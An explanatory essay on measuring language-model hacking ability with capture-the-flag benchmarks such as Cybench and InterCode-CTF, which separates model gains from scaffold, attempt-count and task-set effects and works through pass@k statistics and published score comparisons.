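# Separating model improvement from scaffold and prompting gains in CTF benchmark trends

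## What goes into a CTF score besides the model

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are computer-security puzzles. To solve one, a participant exploits a weakness in a program, file or website to recover a short hidden string of text called the flag. Security specialists commonly train on these challenges, and since 2023 researchers have also used them to measure how well language models can hack. Researchers usually report a solve rate, which is the share of a benchmark's challenges for which the system submitted the correct flag.

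Solve rates have climbed fast. When the Cybench benchmark was released, the best model solved 17.5% of it (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024, *Cybench*). According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic later reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark "saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another.

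Every CTF score measures an agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model only produces text, so another program must run the commands it writes and return the output. This program, with its prompts, tools and memory, is the scaffold (many authors call it a harness).

### Flags and the four benchmarks

One easy challenge supplies a program file and asks the solver to find the flag without running the program. Program files contain readable text among the machine code, and a standard Unix command prints that text. Flags in this benchmark begin with "picoCTF", so searching the output for that prefix finds the flag. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues) shows OpenAI's GPT-4 solving the challenge in four steps. The model lists the directory, checks that the command exists, runs it with the search, and submits the flag.

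A program scores each attempt by comparing the submitted string with the stored flag and returning 1 or 0, so no judge is needed. In harder challenges, the flag is also evidence of a working attack. For a Cybench task about a website with one-time passwords, the agent gets a copy of the site's code with a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a separate server. To reach it, the agent has to log in with leaked credentials and then exploit a bug in the password check. However, the program checks only the string. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that even when developers train agents on successful runs, they rely on the flag alone to validate a run and don't examine how the agent got it.

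Four benchmarks recur in this literature. Yang and colleagues built InterCode-CTF from 100 tasks in picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. They needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task, and GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. NYU CTF Bench is harder. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) built it from 200 university-level challenges in New York University's yearly competition and checked by hand that each still worked.

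Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. It lists how long the first human team took to solve each task, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The XBOW benchmark has 104 web-security challenges. de Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, describes how the security company XBOW had outside testing firms write them. Three months later, Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, announced their public release and asked AI developers to keep them out of training data to prevent contamination, where a model has seen the solutions in training and may recite them.

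### One run, turn by turn

Another run in Yang and colleagues' paper shows how the scaffold contributes. The task text names a compressed disk image, a file somewhere on it, and a forensic toolkit that may help. In each turn, the model issues an action and sees the result. On the first turn, the agent unpacks the image. On the second, it tries to install the toolkit and finds that the benchmark's makers had already installed the newest version. On the third, it lists the disk's partitions and finds that the main one starts at sector 2048. On the fourth, it searches that partition for the file name and gets the file's index number. It prints the file on the fifth turn and submits the flag on the sixth.

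People made choices at each of these points before the model produced any output. Yang and colleagues' prompt permits only Bash or Python commands, with no comments or explanations, so the model cannot reason in writing before it acts. In one failed run, GPT-4 wrote a plain-English sentence on its fifth of ten turns and got nothing back. The prompt also contains worked demonstrations, one of which is the easy "search the file" challenge, including its flag. If GPT-4 had been given this prompt when it solved that challenge, the solve is very little evidence of its ability.

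The scaffold also determines how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. Cybench's scaffold keeps only the initial prompt and the last three turns, so in the disk-image run, the partition table from turn 3 would be gone at turn 7 unless the model had copied what it needed into a later response. A scaffold can also limit how much of each output the model sees. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) started from an InterCode-CTF setup that cut every output to 500 characters, so the model never saw a flag that appeared after that point. They also found that agents often discovered the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it.

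The scoring rule also affects the score. Suppose the agent in the easy challenge stops after its third step, with the flag on the screen. InterCode-CTF would score this 0 because the agent submitted nothing, while Cybench would score it 1 because its evaluator also accepts a flag that appears in the output.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran 17 models on Cybench with a deliberately simple scaffold that still gave them far more room to work than the original scaffold did.

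| Setup | Limit per attempt | Earlier turns the model sees | What the model may write or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF baseline, as in Turtayev and colleagues | 10 turns | Last 5, with outputs cut to 500 characters | Bash and Python commands |
| Cybench, Zhang and colleagues | 15 turns | Last 3 | Reflection, plan, thought and log, then one Bash command or an answer |
| Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues | 50 messages, 2 million tokens | All, until the model's context is full | Bash, Python and a file editor |

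Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, attempts and computing power. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores lower on a test than it would in a better setup.

### The score as a function

Four things therefore determine a score:

score = f(model, scaffold, budget, task set)

The budget covers the number of turns, the number of attempts and the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the agent may process in one attempt. More exactly, f is the probability that this model in this scaffold with this budget produces the flag, averaged over the challenges in the task set. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in much the same way, as a model, a memory and a scaffold inside two loops, with at most N turns in the inner loop and at most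 k attempts in the outer one.

The last three arguments can matter a lot. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the software framework under InterCode-CTF, includes tests on database queries. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of them with a single turn and 73.7% with up to ten turns and feedback. The effect of prompting style was less predictable. With GPT-3.5, a prompt that asks for a written thought before each action raised the score on database queries from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered it on Bash tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. These tests use the same loop of action and result as CTF tasks, though they don't involve hacking.

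From the formula, we can define the model effect as the change in score when only the model is replaced, and the scaffold effect as the change when only the scaffold is replaced. Comparing headline scores from 2023 and 2026 usually isolates neither effect, because everything in the formula's brackets has changed. The two effects also may not add up to the total change in score, since Zhang and colleagues found that the same change of scaffold could help one model and hurt another.

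### Scores over several attempts

Agents are erratic. Turtayev and colleagues watched the same agent solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another with identical settings. Many testers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a challenge succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most now use. Run the agent n times on a challenge, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

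pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain nothing but failures.

If three of ten runs succeed, the plain success rate, pass@1, is 30%. There are C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of runs, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. By the same calculation, the same ten runs give a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

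Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p = c/n gives a biased estimate. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and you run it twice. It fails both times with probability 1/4, succeeds once with probability 1/2 and succeeds twice with probability 1/4. The formula gives 0, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%, an underestimate. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%, the true value.

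For a whole benchmark, testers average pass@k over the challenges. Pass@10 can't be calculated from a benchmark's average pass@1, because it also depends on how the agent's successes are spread across challenges. An agent with a 30% chance on every challenge has a pass@10 of about 97%, while one that always solves the same 30% of challenges and never the rest has a pass@10 of 30%. Wei and colleagues list values of k from 3 to 30 in published cyber evaluations.

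### Two readings of a rising line

If solve rates rise with model release date, newer models may be able to do things that older ones could not, or older models may already have been able to solve many of the challenges, and early testers got too little out of them. News coverage usually gives the first explanation. For example, Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, describes models as outpacing the benchmarks. Turtayev and colleagues favor the second explanation for InterCode-CTF, where they reached 95% with models already on the market after earlier teams had reported 29% and 40%.

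If new models solve more of the same tasks than old ones with the same scaffold and budget, that supports the view that the models themselves have improved. The support is stronger if the old model still scores low after people have worked hard on its scaffold. An old model whose score climbs close to the new one's when testers change only the setup around it would instead suggest that the gains came from scaffolding and prompting.

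Success in these tests is more conclusive than failure. If an old model succeeds, it had the ability, provided the agent got its flags by solving the challenges. If it fails, that may only mean that nobody has found the right scaffold yet. Using the same setup for every model can also be unfair. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 2,000 tokens and found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer kind of model that reasons at length before it answers, often returned nothing. They raised its cap to 32,768 tokens. If they had kept the original cap, they would have scored the model on empty answers.

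How much these factors matter depends on the reader's purpose. A risk assessor wants to know what a model could do today in the hands of a capable attacker. The past trend in scores hardly bears on that, except as a warning that the latest score may also be too low. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what likely misusers could achieve.

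Wei and colleagues recommend that assessors increase the number of attempts and turns until scores stop rising, and show that they have stopped. With less than $36 of computing, they improved an agent's result on part of InterCode-CTF by more than 40% over a baseline of 0.58. The right number of attempts, k, still depends on the target. Pass@k is the relevant figure when an attacker can try a file on their own machine as often as they like, but a login page that locks after a few failures is closer to pass@1.

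Forecasters need the slope of the trend, and under-elicitation in the early points makes it too steep. Suppose a model scored 30% but could have reached 60%, and its successor scored 90% a year later. The chart would show a gain of 60 points, but the models improved by only 30. The other 30 points came from better testing, which can't add further gains once tests draw out the models' full ability.

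Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this by making two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast uses only scores from their own uniform scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast adds the best public results, which track the real frontier but almost all come from different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The two Cybench forecasts for January 2026 were closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because few people had put much work into elicitation on that benchmark. Anthropic's near-100% result for Claude Opus 4.6, from its own test setup, was far above both. The forecasters had warned that their method left out gains from extra computing at test time, so we can't tell from the miss alone whether the models or the testing had improved faster than expected.

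## Checking whether two published scores are comparable

A reader can check a trend line without running any experiments, by writing down how the testers produced each score on it. Eight details matter most:

- the exact model version, since one name can cover several models
- the tasks, including any that the testers left out or repaired
- the number of attempts, and the k if the score is a pass@k
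- the limits on turns, tokens, time or money
- the tools the agent could use
- internet access, which might let it find published solutions
- any hints
- the scoring rule, including how many guesses the agent gets and how refusals count

Some pairs of published Cybench scores differ only in the model, some only in the setup, and some in both.

### One model at 17.5% and 25.3%

In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 Cybench tasks (17.5%). It had one attempt per task and 15 turns per attempt, and in each turn it could read up to 6,000 tokens and write up to 2,000. The hardest task it solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes.

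In November 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They reported a mean success rate of 26.5% on Cybench, and the hardest task the model solved had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes. Plotting this result beside the earlier one would show a gain of nine points in a few months and success on much harder tasks.

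Most of that gain did not come from the model. The US institute, which ran the Cybench part alone, allowed 100 turns and ran every task ten times. Its agent could see the results of all its earlier steps and had Python, file-editing tools and Ghidra, which translates machine code into readable code. The institute had also fixed bugs in some tasks.

The model versions also differed. Anthropic released one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October, and the 26.5% score is from the October version. Zhang and colleagues first posted their paper in August, so they almost certainly tested the June version. The US institute also ran the June version in its own setup, where it scored 25.3%. Of the nine-point difference, 7.8 points therefore came with the new setup and 1.2 with the new model.

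The jump from 11 to 75 minutes mostly disappears as well. The June release also solved the 75-minute task, in one run out of ten, and the October release solved it in two. The hardest task solved is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task in each run has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs.

Extra attempts don't explain the higher solve rate, though. The 25.3% is an average over runs, and Claude scored only 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts per task and counted the best. The turn limit probably explains part of the difference. The US institute found that success rates dropped significantly at 15 turns, while cutting the limit from 100 to 50 lowered the October release's score by less than one point.

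In December, a month after their earlier report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 and reran the older models. The early version of o1 had trouble formatting its tool calls, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. The October Claude scored 29.8%, up from 26.5% in November, with the same 100 turns and ten runs. GPT-4o rose by two points, and o1-preview's score didn't change. It is safer to compare o1's 34.5% with the 29.8% from the same report than with the 26.5% from November.

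For the November test, the institutes tuned their agents particularly for the two Claude releases, which may have disadvantaged GPT-4o and o1-preview.

### Attempts and missing tasks in later reports

Developers' own reports vary more. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI reported pass@12 for o3, estimated from 16 runs, and Anthropic reported pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%. With the estimator from the previous section, a single success in 16 runs gives a pass@12 of 75%.

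The o3 figure probably comes from OpenAI's own CTF challenges rather than from Cybench. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) sorts the company's challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. o1 solved 13% of the professional-level ones with 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds of tool use in each. Cybench's tasks are also professional-level, but the early version of o1 that the US institute tested solved 45% of them with ten attempts. Two scores are therefore not comparable just because both are labelled "professional-level CTF".

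Anthropic tested its models on 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary's Cybench table lists a pass@1 of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, each from 30 runs per task. Mythos Preview also scored 100%, from ten runs.

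If Opus 4.6 failed all five missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 87.5%. Opus 4.5 would score between 78% and 90%, depending on how many of the five it solved. Both models solve most of Cybench either way, but the missing tasks could be the hardest of those still unsolved.

System cards can also change after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several corrections from February, including a revised score on one benchmark and a more specific name for another. It helps to record the date of the version you used.

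### Which points can be joined

A Cybench score can fall a long way when the test conditions change. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), an independent test, ran 39 tasks three times each, with a cost limit of $2.10 per attempt for most models. It allowed three guesses at the flag and counted refusals as failures. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tool, which the paper attributes to its policy filter rather than a lack of ability. DeepSeek v4 Flash's score rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when the cost limit was raised from $0.80 to $2.10.

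*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used a version of Cybench that splits the 40 tasks into 171 smaller questions, such as which file contains a password. The models had one attempt and five steps per question, with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 29.2% of the questions.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Runs per task | Main limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 1 | 15 turns | 17.5% |
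| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | US AISI and UK AISI, November | 40, some repaired | 10 | 100 turns | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | US AISI and UK AISI, November | 40, some repaired | 10 | 100 turns | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | US AISI and UK AISI, December | 40, some repaired | 10 | 100 turns, revised agent | 29.8% |
| o1 (early version) | US AISI and UK AISI, December | 40, some repaired | 10 | 100 turns, revised agent | 34.5% |
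| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 35 | 30 | Not in the summary | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | 30 | Not in the summary | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kassianik and colleagues | 39 | 3 | $2.10 per attempt | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Mayoral-Vilches | 171 questions | 1 | 5 steps per question | 29.2% |

All the scores in the table are averages over single attempts. If you plotted only the Claude models by release date, the scores would come close to the maximum in early 2026 and then fall sharply, and you would wrongly conclude that later models had lost most of their hacking ability.

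The June and October releases can be compared using the scores in the November report, and the October release and o1 using those in the December report. The two June scores can also be compared to measure the effect of the setup. Anthropic's 89% and 100% are probably comparable, since they share a developer, a subset and a scoring measure, but there is some doubt about the reasoning settings. The summary of the Mythos card describes runs without extended thinking, while Mayoral-Vilches describes Anthropic's Cybench scores as using it.

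The scores of 100% for Opus 4.6 and 76.2% for Opus 4.8 shouldn't be joined in one trend line. Refusals explain little of the drop, because Opus 4.8 refused only 5 of its 117 attempts. The cost limit, the tools and the extra tasks could all have contributed.

The 29.2% for Opus 5.5 looks wrong even next to old results from a similar test. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same kind of guiding questions, also with one attempt and five turns for each, and it scored 43.9%. The two studies average their results differently, and Mayoral-Vilches had only 38 of the 40 task environments running for Opus 5.5, but these differences hardly explain why a newer model did so much worse. I would treat the 29.2% as a sign of a problem in the setup. Mayoral-Vilches also works for a company that makes competing security models, one of which scored 56.1% on this test.

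Scoring rules can greatly distort results in this format. For another model, Kolibri-1, Mayoral-Vilches found that the original program for reading answers gave 4 correct out of 171, while a different rule applied to the same transcripts gave 9.

Hints can change which model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues reported three measures in the original Cybench paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most flags without guidance (17.5%), GPT-4o found the most after a series of guiding questions (also 17.5%), and o1-preview answered the largest share of those questions (46.8%). A chart labeled "best Cybench score" could use any of the three measures.

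The full rise from 17.5% to 100% compares two scores that differ in almost everything on the checklist. The known change of setup raised the June Claude's score by about 8 points, which leaves a very large gap to 100%. But that gain is from only one team using one new setup in 2024.

### Forty tasks are a small sample

On a 40-task benchmark, one task is worth 2.5 percentage points. With a single attempt per task, the standard error of a solve rate p on n tasks is

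√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a score of 17.5% on 40 tasks is 6.0 points. The US institute calculated its standard errors from the spread of scores across tasks and got 6.6 points for the October Claude, which scored 26.5%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the interval for that score runs from about 14% to 39%.

This interval describes how the agent might do on a different set of 40 similar tasks. More runs on the same tasks barely shrink it. If two agents attempt the same 40 tasks, though, the choice of tasks affects both, so it is more useful to estimate how much their scores would change if you ran them again.

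The US institute's task-by-task results can be used to estimate how much luck affects a score. The June Claude always solved or always failed 33 of the 40 tasks, so luck affected only seven. That gives a standard error from luck of about 2.9 points for one pass through the benchmark, and 0.9 for the average of ten. If Zhang and colleagues' setup was about as noisy, the 7.8-point gap between the two June scores is more than 2.5 times its expected error. The new setup very likely raised the score on these tasks. The 1.2-point gap between the June and October releases is about the size of its error, so it could easily be luck.

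The rise from 26.5% to 29.8% for the October Claude is about three times as large as chance would usually produce, which suggests the revised agent helped. The institutes warn that their error bars do not account for this kind of change.

Looking at individual tasks can also strengthen a comparison, but the evidence may still be weak. In the December test, o1 solved 18 tasks at least once, including all 14 that the October Claude solved. If the two models were equally likely to win each of the four tasks on which they differed, one of them would still win all four one time in eight.

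### Why points near 0% and 100% mislead

Moving from 50% to 55% cuts an agent's failures by a tenth. Moving from 94% to 99% cuts them by five-sixths, yet both gains look the same on a chart. Log-odds treat them differently:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gain from 50% to 55% is 0.20 on this scale, and the gain from 94% to 99% is 1.84.

With a better setup, the June Claude's score rose from 17.5% to 25.3%, a gain of 7.8 points, or 0.47 in log-odds. The gain from Opus 4.5's 89% to Sonnet 4.6's 96% is only 7 points, but it is 1.09 in log-odds, more than twice as large. A straight line through the percentages would make progress seem to slow near the top even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

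Converting scores to log-odds doesn't fix a saturated benchmark, because it magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. Going from 20 to 21 solved tasks out of 40 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72. Near the top, one repaired task or one lucky run could therefore look like a big advance. At exactly 100% the log-odds are infinite, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview can't be ranked.

A model with a perfect score may also still fail some similar tasks. A model that solves 92% of similar tasks would pass all 35 in a random sample about one time in twenty. Running each task 30 times shows that Opus 4.6 is reliable on those 35 tasks, but gives almost no information about how it would do on others.

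Low scores also hide differences between models. In the November test, all four models failed 25 of the 40 tasks on all ten attempts. On one of those tasks, one model might have been one step from the flag while another had made no progress, and both would get zero. This is why Zhang and colleagues added the guiding questions.

### Proposals for disclosing scaffolds

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if testers published their setups in a standard form. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card". Its seven parts cover where the agent runs and its step limits, its tools, the text it sees, its loop and retry rules, what it logs, how it checks its work, and what it needs permission to do. They would accept a ranking of models only if all the models used the same scaffold or each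 was tested with several. In their own coding tests, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice of model.

In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) propose a record with eight components and a fixed core of required fields. They also want a record of each run that covers the starting configuration, any important changes and the final state. Some agents can now edit their own tools and instructions, so a description of the released product may not match what ran. They would keep the record of changes somewhere the agent can't write to.

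Either form would have made the gap between 17.5% and 25.3% easier to explain. But both mainly describe the scaffold, so readers would still need to know the value of k and which tasks the testers left out.

The main objection to a public record is that companies may regard their scaffold designs as proprietary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that vendors compete on these designs. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge the objection but answer that the record needn't include source code or private prompts. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of the confidential files and keep the originals for authorized auditors. Gertler and colleagues also suggest generating the record automatically from the agent's configuration where possible, to limit the work involved.

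I find this answer convincing for most of the checklist. A turn limit, a list of omitted tasks or a value of k reveals very little about how a scaffold works. The prompts and retry logic are more sensitive, so an auditor may be the best available compromise for those. Gertler and colleagues expect the pressure to disclose to come from leaderboards that refuse entries without these details and from large customers that demand them before buying.

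Disclosure won't stop a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing only the result from the one that gives its model the best score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave that problem open. Requiring everyone to use one scaffold would prevent it, but they worry that this would slow improvements to scaffolds.

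## Giving older models a better agent on InterCode-CTF

Published scores can show that two setups differed, but not how far the older setup held its model back. Measuring that requires running an older model again with a better agent. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research did this with OpenAI models on InterCode-CTF, where their best agent reached 95%.

### Four totals on three task sets

A chart of the best-known InterCode-CTF results through December 2024 would have four points. In 2023, Yang and colleagues' agent solved 40 of 100 tasks with GPT-4. In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. In September 2024, Talor Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 of 100 for EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools. In December, Turtayev and colleagues reported 81 of 85.

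Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve depend on unavailable internet resources, two require the model to see images, and one requires website metadata that no longer matches the stored flag. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100 tasks, so it solved between 57 and 72 of the other 85, depending on how many of the omitted tasks it solved. Its score on the smaller set is between 67% and 85%, well below 95%.

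The range for GPT-4's 40 solves is narrower because Yang and colleagues published their results by category. Three of the omitted tasks are in binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs), where GPT-4 solved nothing. At most 12 of its 40 solves can therefore be among the omitted tasks, so it solved between 28 and 40 of the remaining 85.

DeepMind's task set is harder to reconstruct. Turtayev and colleagues write that DeepMind excluded the same 15 tasks and seven more, but that would leave 78 tasks, not 81. According to the documentation for a British government version of *InterCode*, DeepMind's main text mentions 19 excluded tasks, which leaves 81, but its appendix lists 26, which would leave 74. Nineteen of those 26 need internet access, and they are Turtayev and colleagues' twelve internet tasks plus the seven extra ones. The two image tasks and the metadata task that Turtayev and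 colleagues excluded are not on DeepMind's list.

Turtayev and colleagues were therefore probably wrong about those three tasks, and DeepMind probably did run them. If so, the two teams had 78 tasks in common. DeepMind's agent solved 21 to 24 of them, and Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved 74 to 78. If DeepMind's appendix is right instead, Gemini's score rises only from 30% to 32%.

| Date | Result | Published total | Possible total on the 85 tasks |
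|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 40/100 | 28–40 (33–47%) |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.0 | 24/81 | 21–31 (25–36%) |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA | 72/100 | 57–72 (67–85%) |
| December 2024 | Turtayev and colleagues | 81/85 | 81 (95%) |

The choice of tasks can't explain the rise. But the model, the scaffold and the number of attempts also changed between these results, so the table doesn't show which of them caused it.

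### What changed in the agent

Turtayev and colleagues started from the original InterCode loop, with its short history and heavily cut outputs. They read the logs of its runs and fixed the problems they found:

- They let the model see its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output.
- They raised the limit from 10 turns to 12.
- They moved to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, and installed the tools and Python packages that the model had tried to use. They also added a program for attacking RSA encryption.
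- They turned on structured output, a feature of GPT-4o that makes the model reply in a fixed format. The old scaffold had to pick commands out of free text.

They left out interactive tools like EnIGMA's. On top of these changes, they tried four ways of organizing the model's work.

In Plan&Solve, the agent lists the files, writes a plan and follows it, then plans again before the sixth turn. This method solved 56 of the 85 tasks in one attempt. In ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), the model writes a thought before each action, based on the task and what it has seen so far. ReAct solved 71 tasks.

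In Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate design, the model proposes five actions, the scaffold tries each from the same starting state, and an evaluator keeps the two most promising. It solved 62 tasks, fewer than plain ReAct. The best design, ReAct&Plan, solved 76 tasks in one attempt. It gave ReAct 30 turns and added a plan before the twelfth turn. OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, wrote the plan, and GPT-4o did everything else.

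The team then gave ReAct and ReAct&Plan five attempts at each task, resetting everything between attempts. With pass@5 scoring, their totals rose to 76 and 81, respectively.

### GPT-4o in the old scaffold and the new

GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in the original loop and 71 with ReAct, a gain of 45. The bar chart in Turtayev and colleagues' paper shows a gain of only 22 in single-attempt results, because it compares GPT-4o's 71 with the 49 tasks that o1-preview solved in the original loop.

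| Setup for GPT-4o | Attempts | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop, 10 turns | 1 | 26 |
| Original loop, 10 turns | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct, 10 turns | 1 | 71 |
| ReAct | 5 | 76 |
| ReAct, 30 turns | 5 | 78 |
| ReAct, 30 turns, plan by GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| ReAct, 30 turns, plan by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o went from solving 26 tasks to solving 71, with one attempt and ten turns in both cases, so the scaffold caused the gain. Luck can't explain it, because GPT-4o solved only 43 tasks at least once in ten attempts with the original loop. At least 28 of the 71 tasks it solved in a single ReAct attempt were therefore tasks it had failed in all ten earlier attempts.

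Comparing the 78 tasks that GPT-4o solved without a planner to the 26 solved with the original loop would overstate the effect of ReAct, because the first test allowed five attempts and 30 turns, while the second allowed one attempt and ten turns.

The measured gain from extra attempts depends on whether they are added before or after the better scaffold. In the original loop, going from one attempt to ten added 17 tasks. With ReAct, going from one to five added only 5, because few unsolved tasks remained. Switching from the original loop to ReAct added 45 tasks when each had one attempt, but 33 when the original loop had ten attempts and ReAct had five.

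The written thoughts also can't account for all 45 tasks. ReAct and Plan&Solve both ran with the longer history, the new tools and structured output. Plan&Solve solved 56 tasks, so replacing it with ReAct added 15. The other 30 came from the basic repairs and planning together. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but they don't report a score for the repaired scaffold without any prompting strategy, so the repairs may have contributed more than ReAct.

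With the old scaffold, GPT-4 also outscored GPT-4o, solving 40 tasks in one attempt against 26, although the GPT-4o version was more than a year newer. A tester who had kept that scaffold as a fixed standard would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking. Formatting is a likely cause of GPT-4o's lower score, since it later solved eight fewer tasks when the team went back to the old way of reading commands.

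Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model, solved 71 tasks in the new scaffold, compared with 40 for GPT-4 and 49 for o1-preview in the old one. The comparison favors GPT-4o-mini, which had five attempts, 30 turns and plans from o1-preview, while the larger models had one attempt and ten turns. But GPT-4 solved only 53 with ten attempts, so extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gap. The plans might explain some of it, since GPT-4o solved three fewer tasks without one and a weaker model may depend on them more.

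Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, found a similar effect with a different agent. They ran GPT-4 Turbo once on each of the 100 tasks. It solved 39 with the original InterCode setup and 73 with their agent, CTFAgent, which has better tools and supplies hints from a database of CTF knowledge. The database came from published solutions to other competitions' challenges, so the hints make this a less pure test of what the model knew. Without them, the agent solved 59.

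CTFAgent also solved some of the tasks that Turtayev and colleagues had left out. For example, it solved two of the four binary-exploitation tasks, and only one of the four is in the 85-task set. Whether some of the "unsolvable" tasks could be solved evidently depended on the test environment, so EnIGMA's 72 may well include a few of them too.

### Why the ablation losses don't add up

Turtayev and colleagues also ran an ablation study, changing one part of the best agent at a time and counting the tasks it lost.

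| Change to the best agent | Solved, of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| Old command parsing, no structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| 10-second limit on commands instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No additional packages | 78 | 3 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
| Plan by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

The losses add up to 33 tasks, while the full gain from GPT-4o's first result was 55. The 33 is too high as a measure of the scaffold's effect because it includes a change of model and counts the planner twice. Without those two rows, the losses add up to 21.

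Part of the reason is that the study never removed several of the main changes. Every version kept ReAct and five attempts, and none restored the short history or the 500-character outputs.

The parts can also substitute for one another. Suppose an agent can solve a task if it has either a preinstalled tool or enough turns to write its own. It still succeeds if only the tool is removed or only the turns are cut, so an ablation that changes one part at a time from the best agent would show no loss on this task. Other tasks need both the tool and the turns, so removing either one makes the agent fail, and the same task is counted as a loss twice. The sum of the losses can therefore be smaller or larger than the total gain.

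Ji and colleagues' results show substitution in a simpler case, with only two parts. The original setup solved 39 tasks, and CTFAgent solved 73 with both its hints and its better tools, a gain of 34. It solved 59 without the hints and 61 without the better tools, so removing each part separately lost 14 and 12 tasks, or 26 in total. Adding each part separately to the original setup gained 20 tasks for the tools and 22 for the hints, or 42 in total. Many tasks evidently required only one of the two, so the credit each part gets depends on whether you add it first or last.

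The smaller losses in Turtayev and colleagues' table may also be noise. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of ten borderline tasks in five attempts. The total number solved would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 tasks, and the difference between two tests would have one of about 2.2. A loss of two or three tasks could therefore easily be due to chance, while losses of eight or ten are probably real.

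The advantage of o1-preview's plans over GPT-4o's is one of these small differences. Turtayev and colleagues credit o1-preview's planning with solving a few tasks that their earlier agents had failed to solve. Still, this means the score of 81 does not come from an older model alone. The best result with only GPT-4o is 79 of 85, or 93%, so the argument about under-elicitation still holds.

### Tuning on the test tasks

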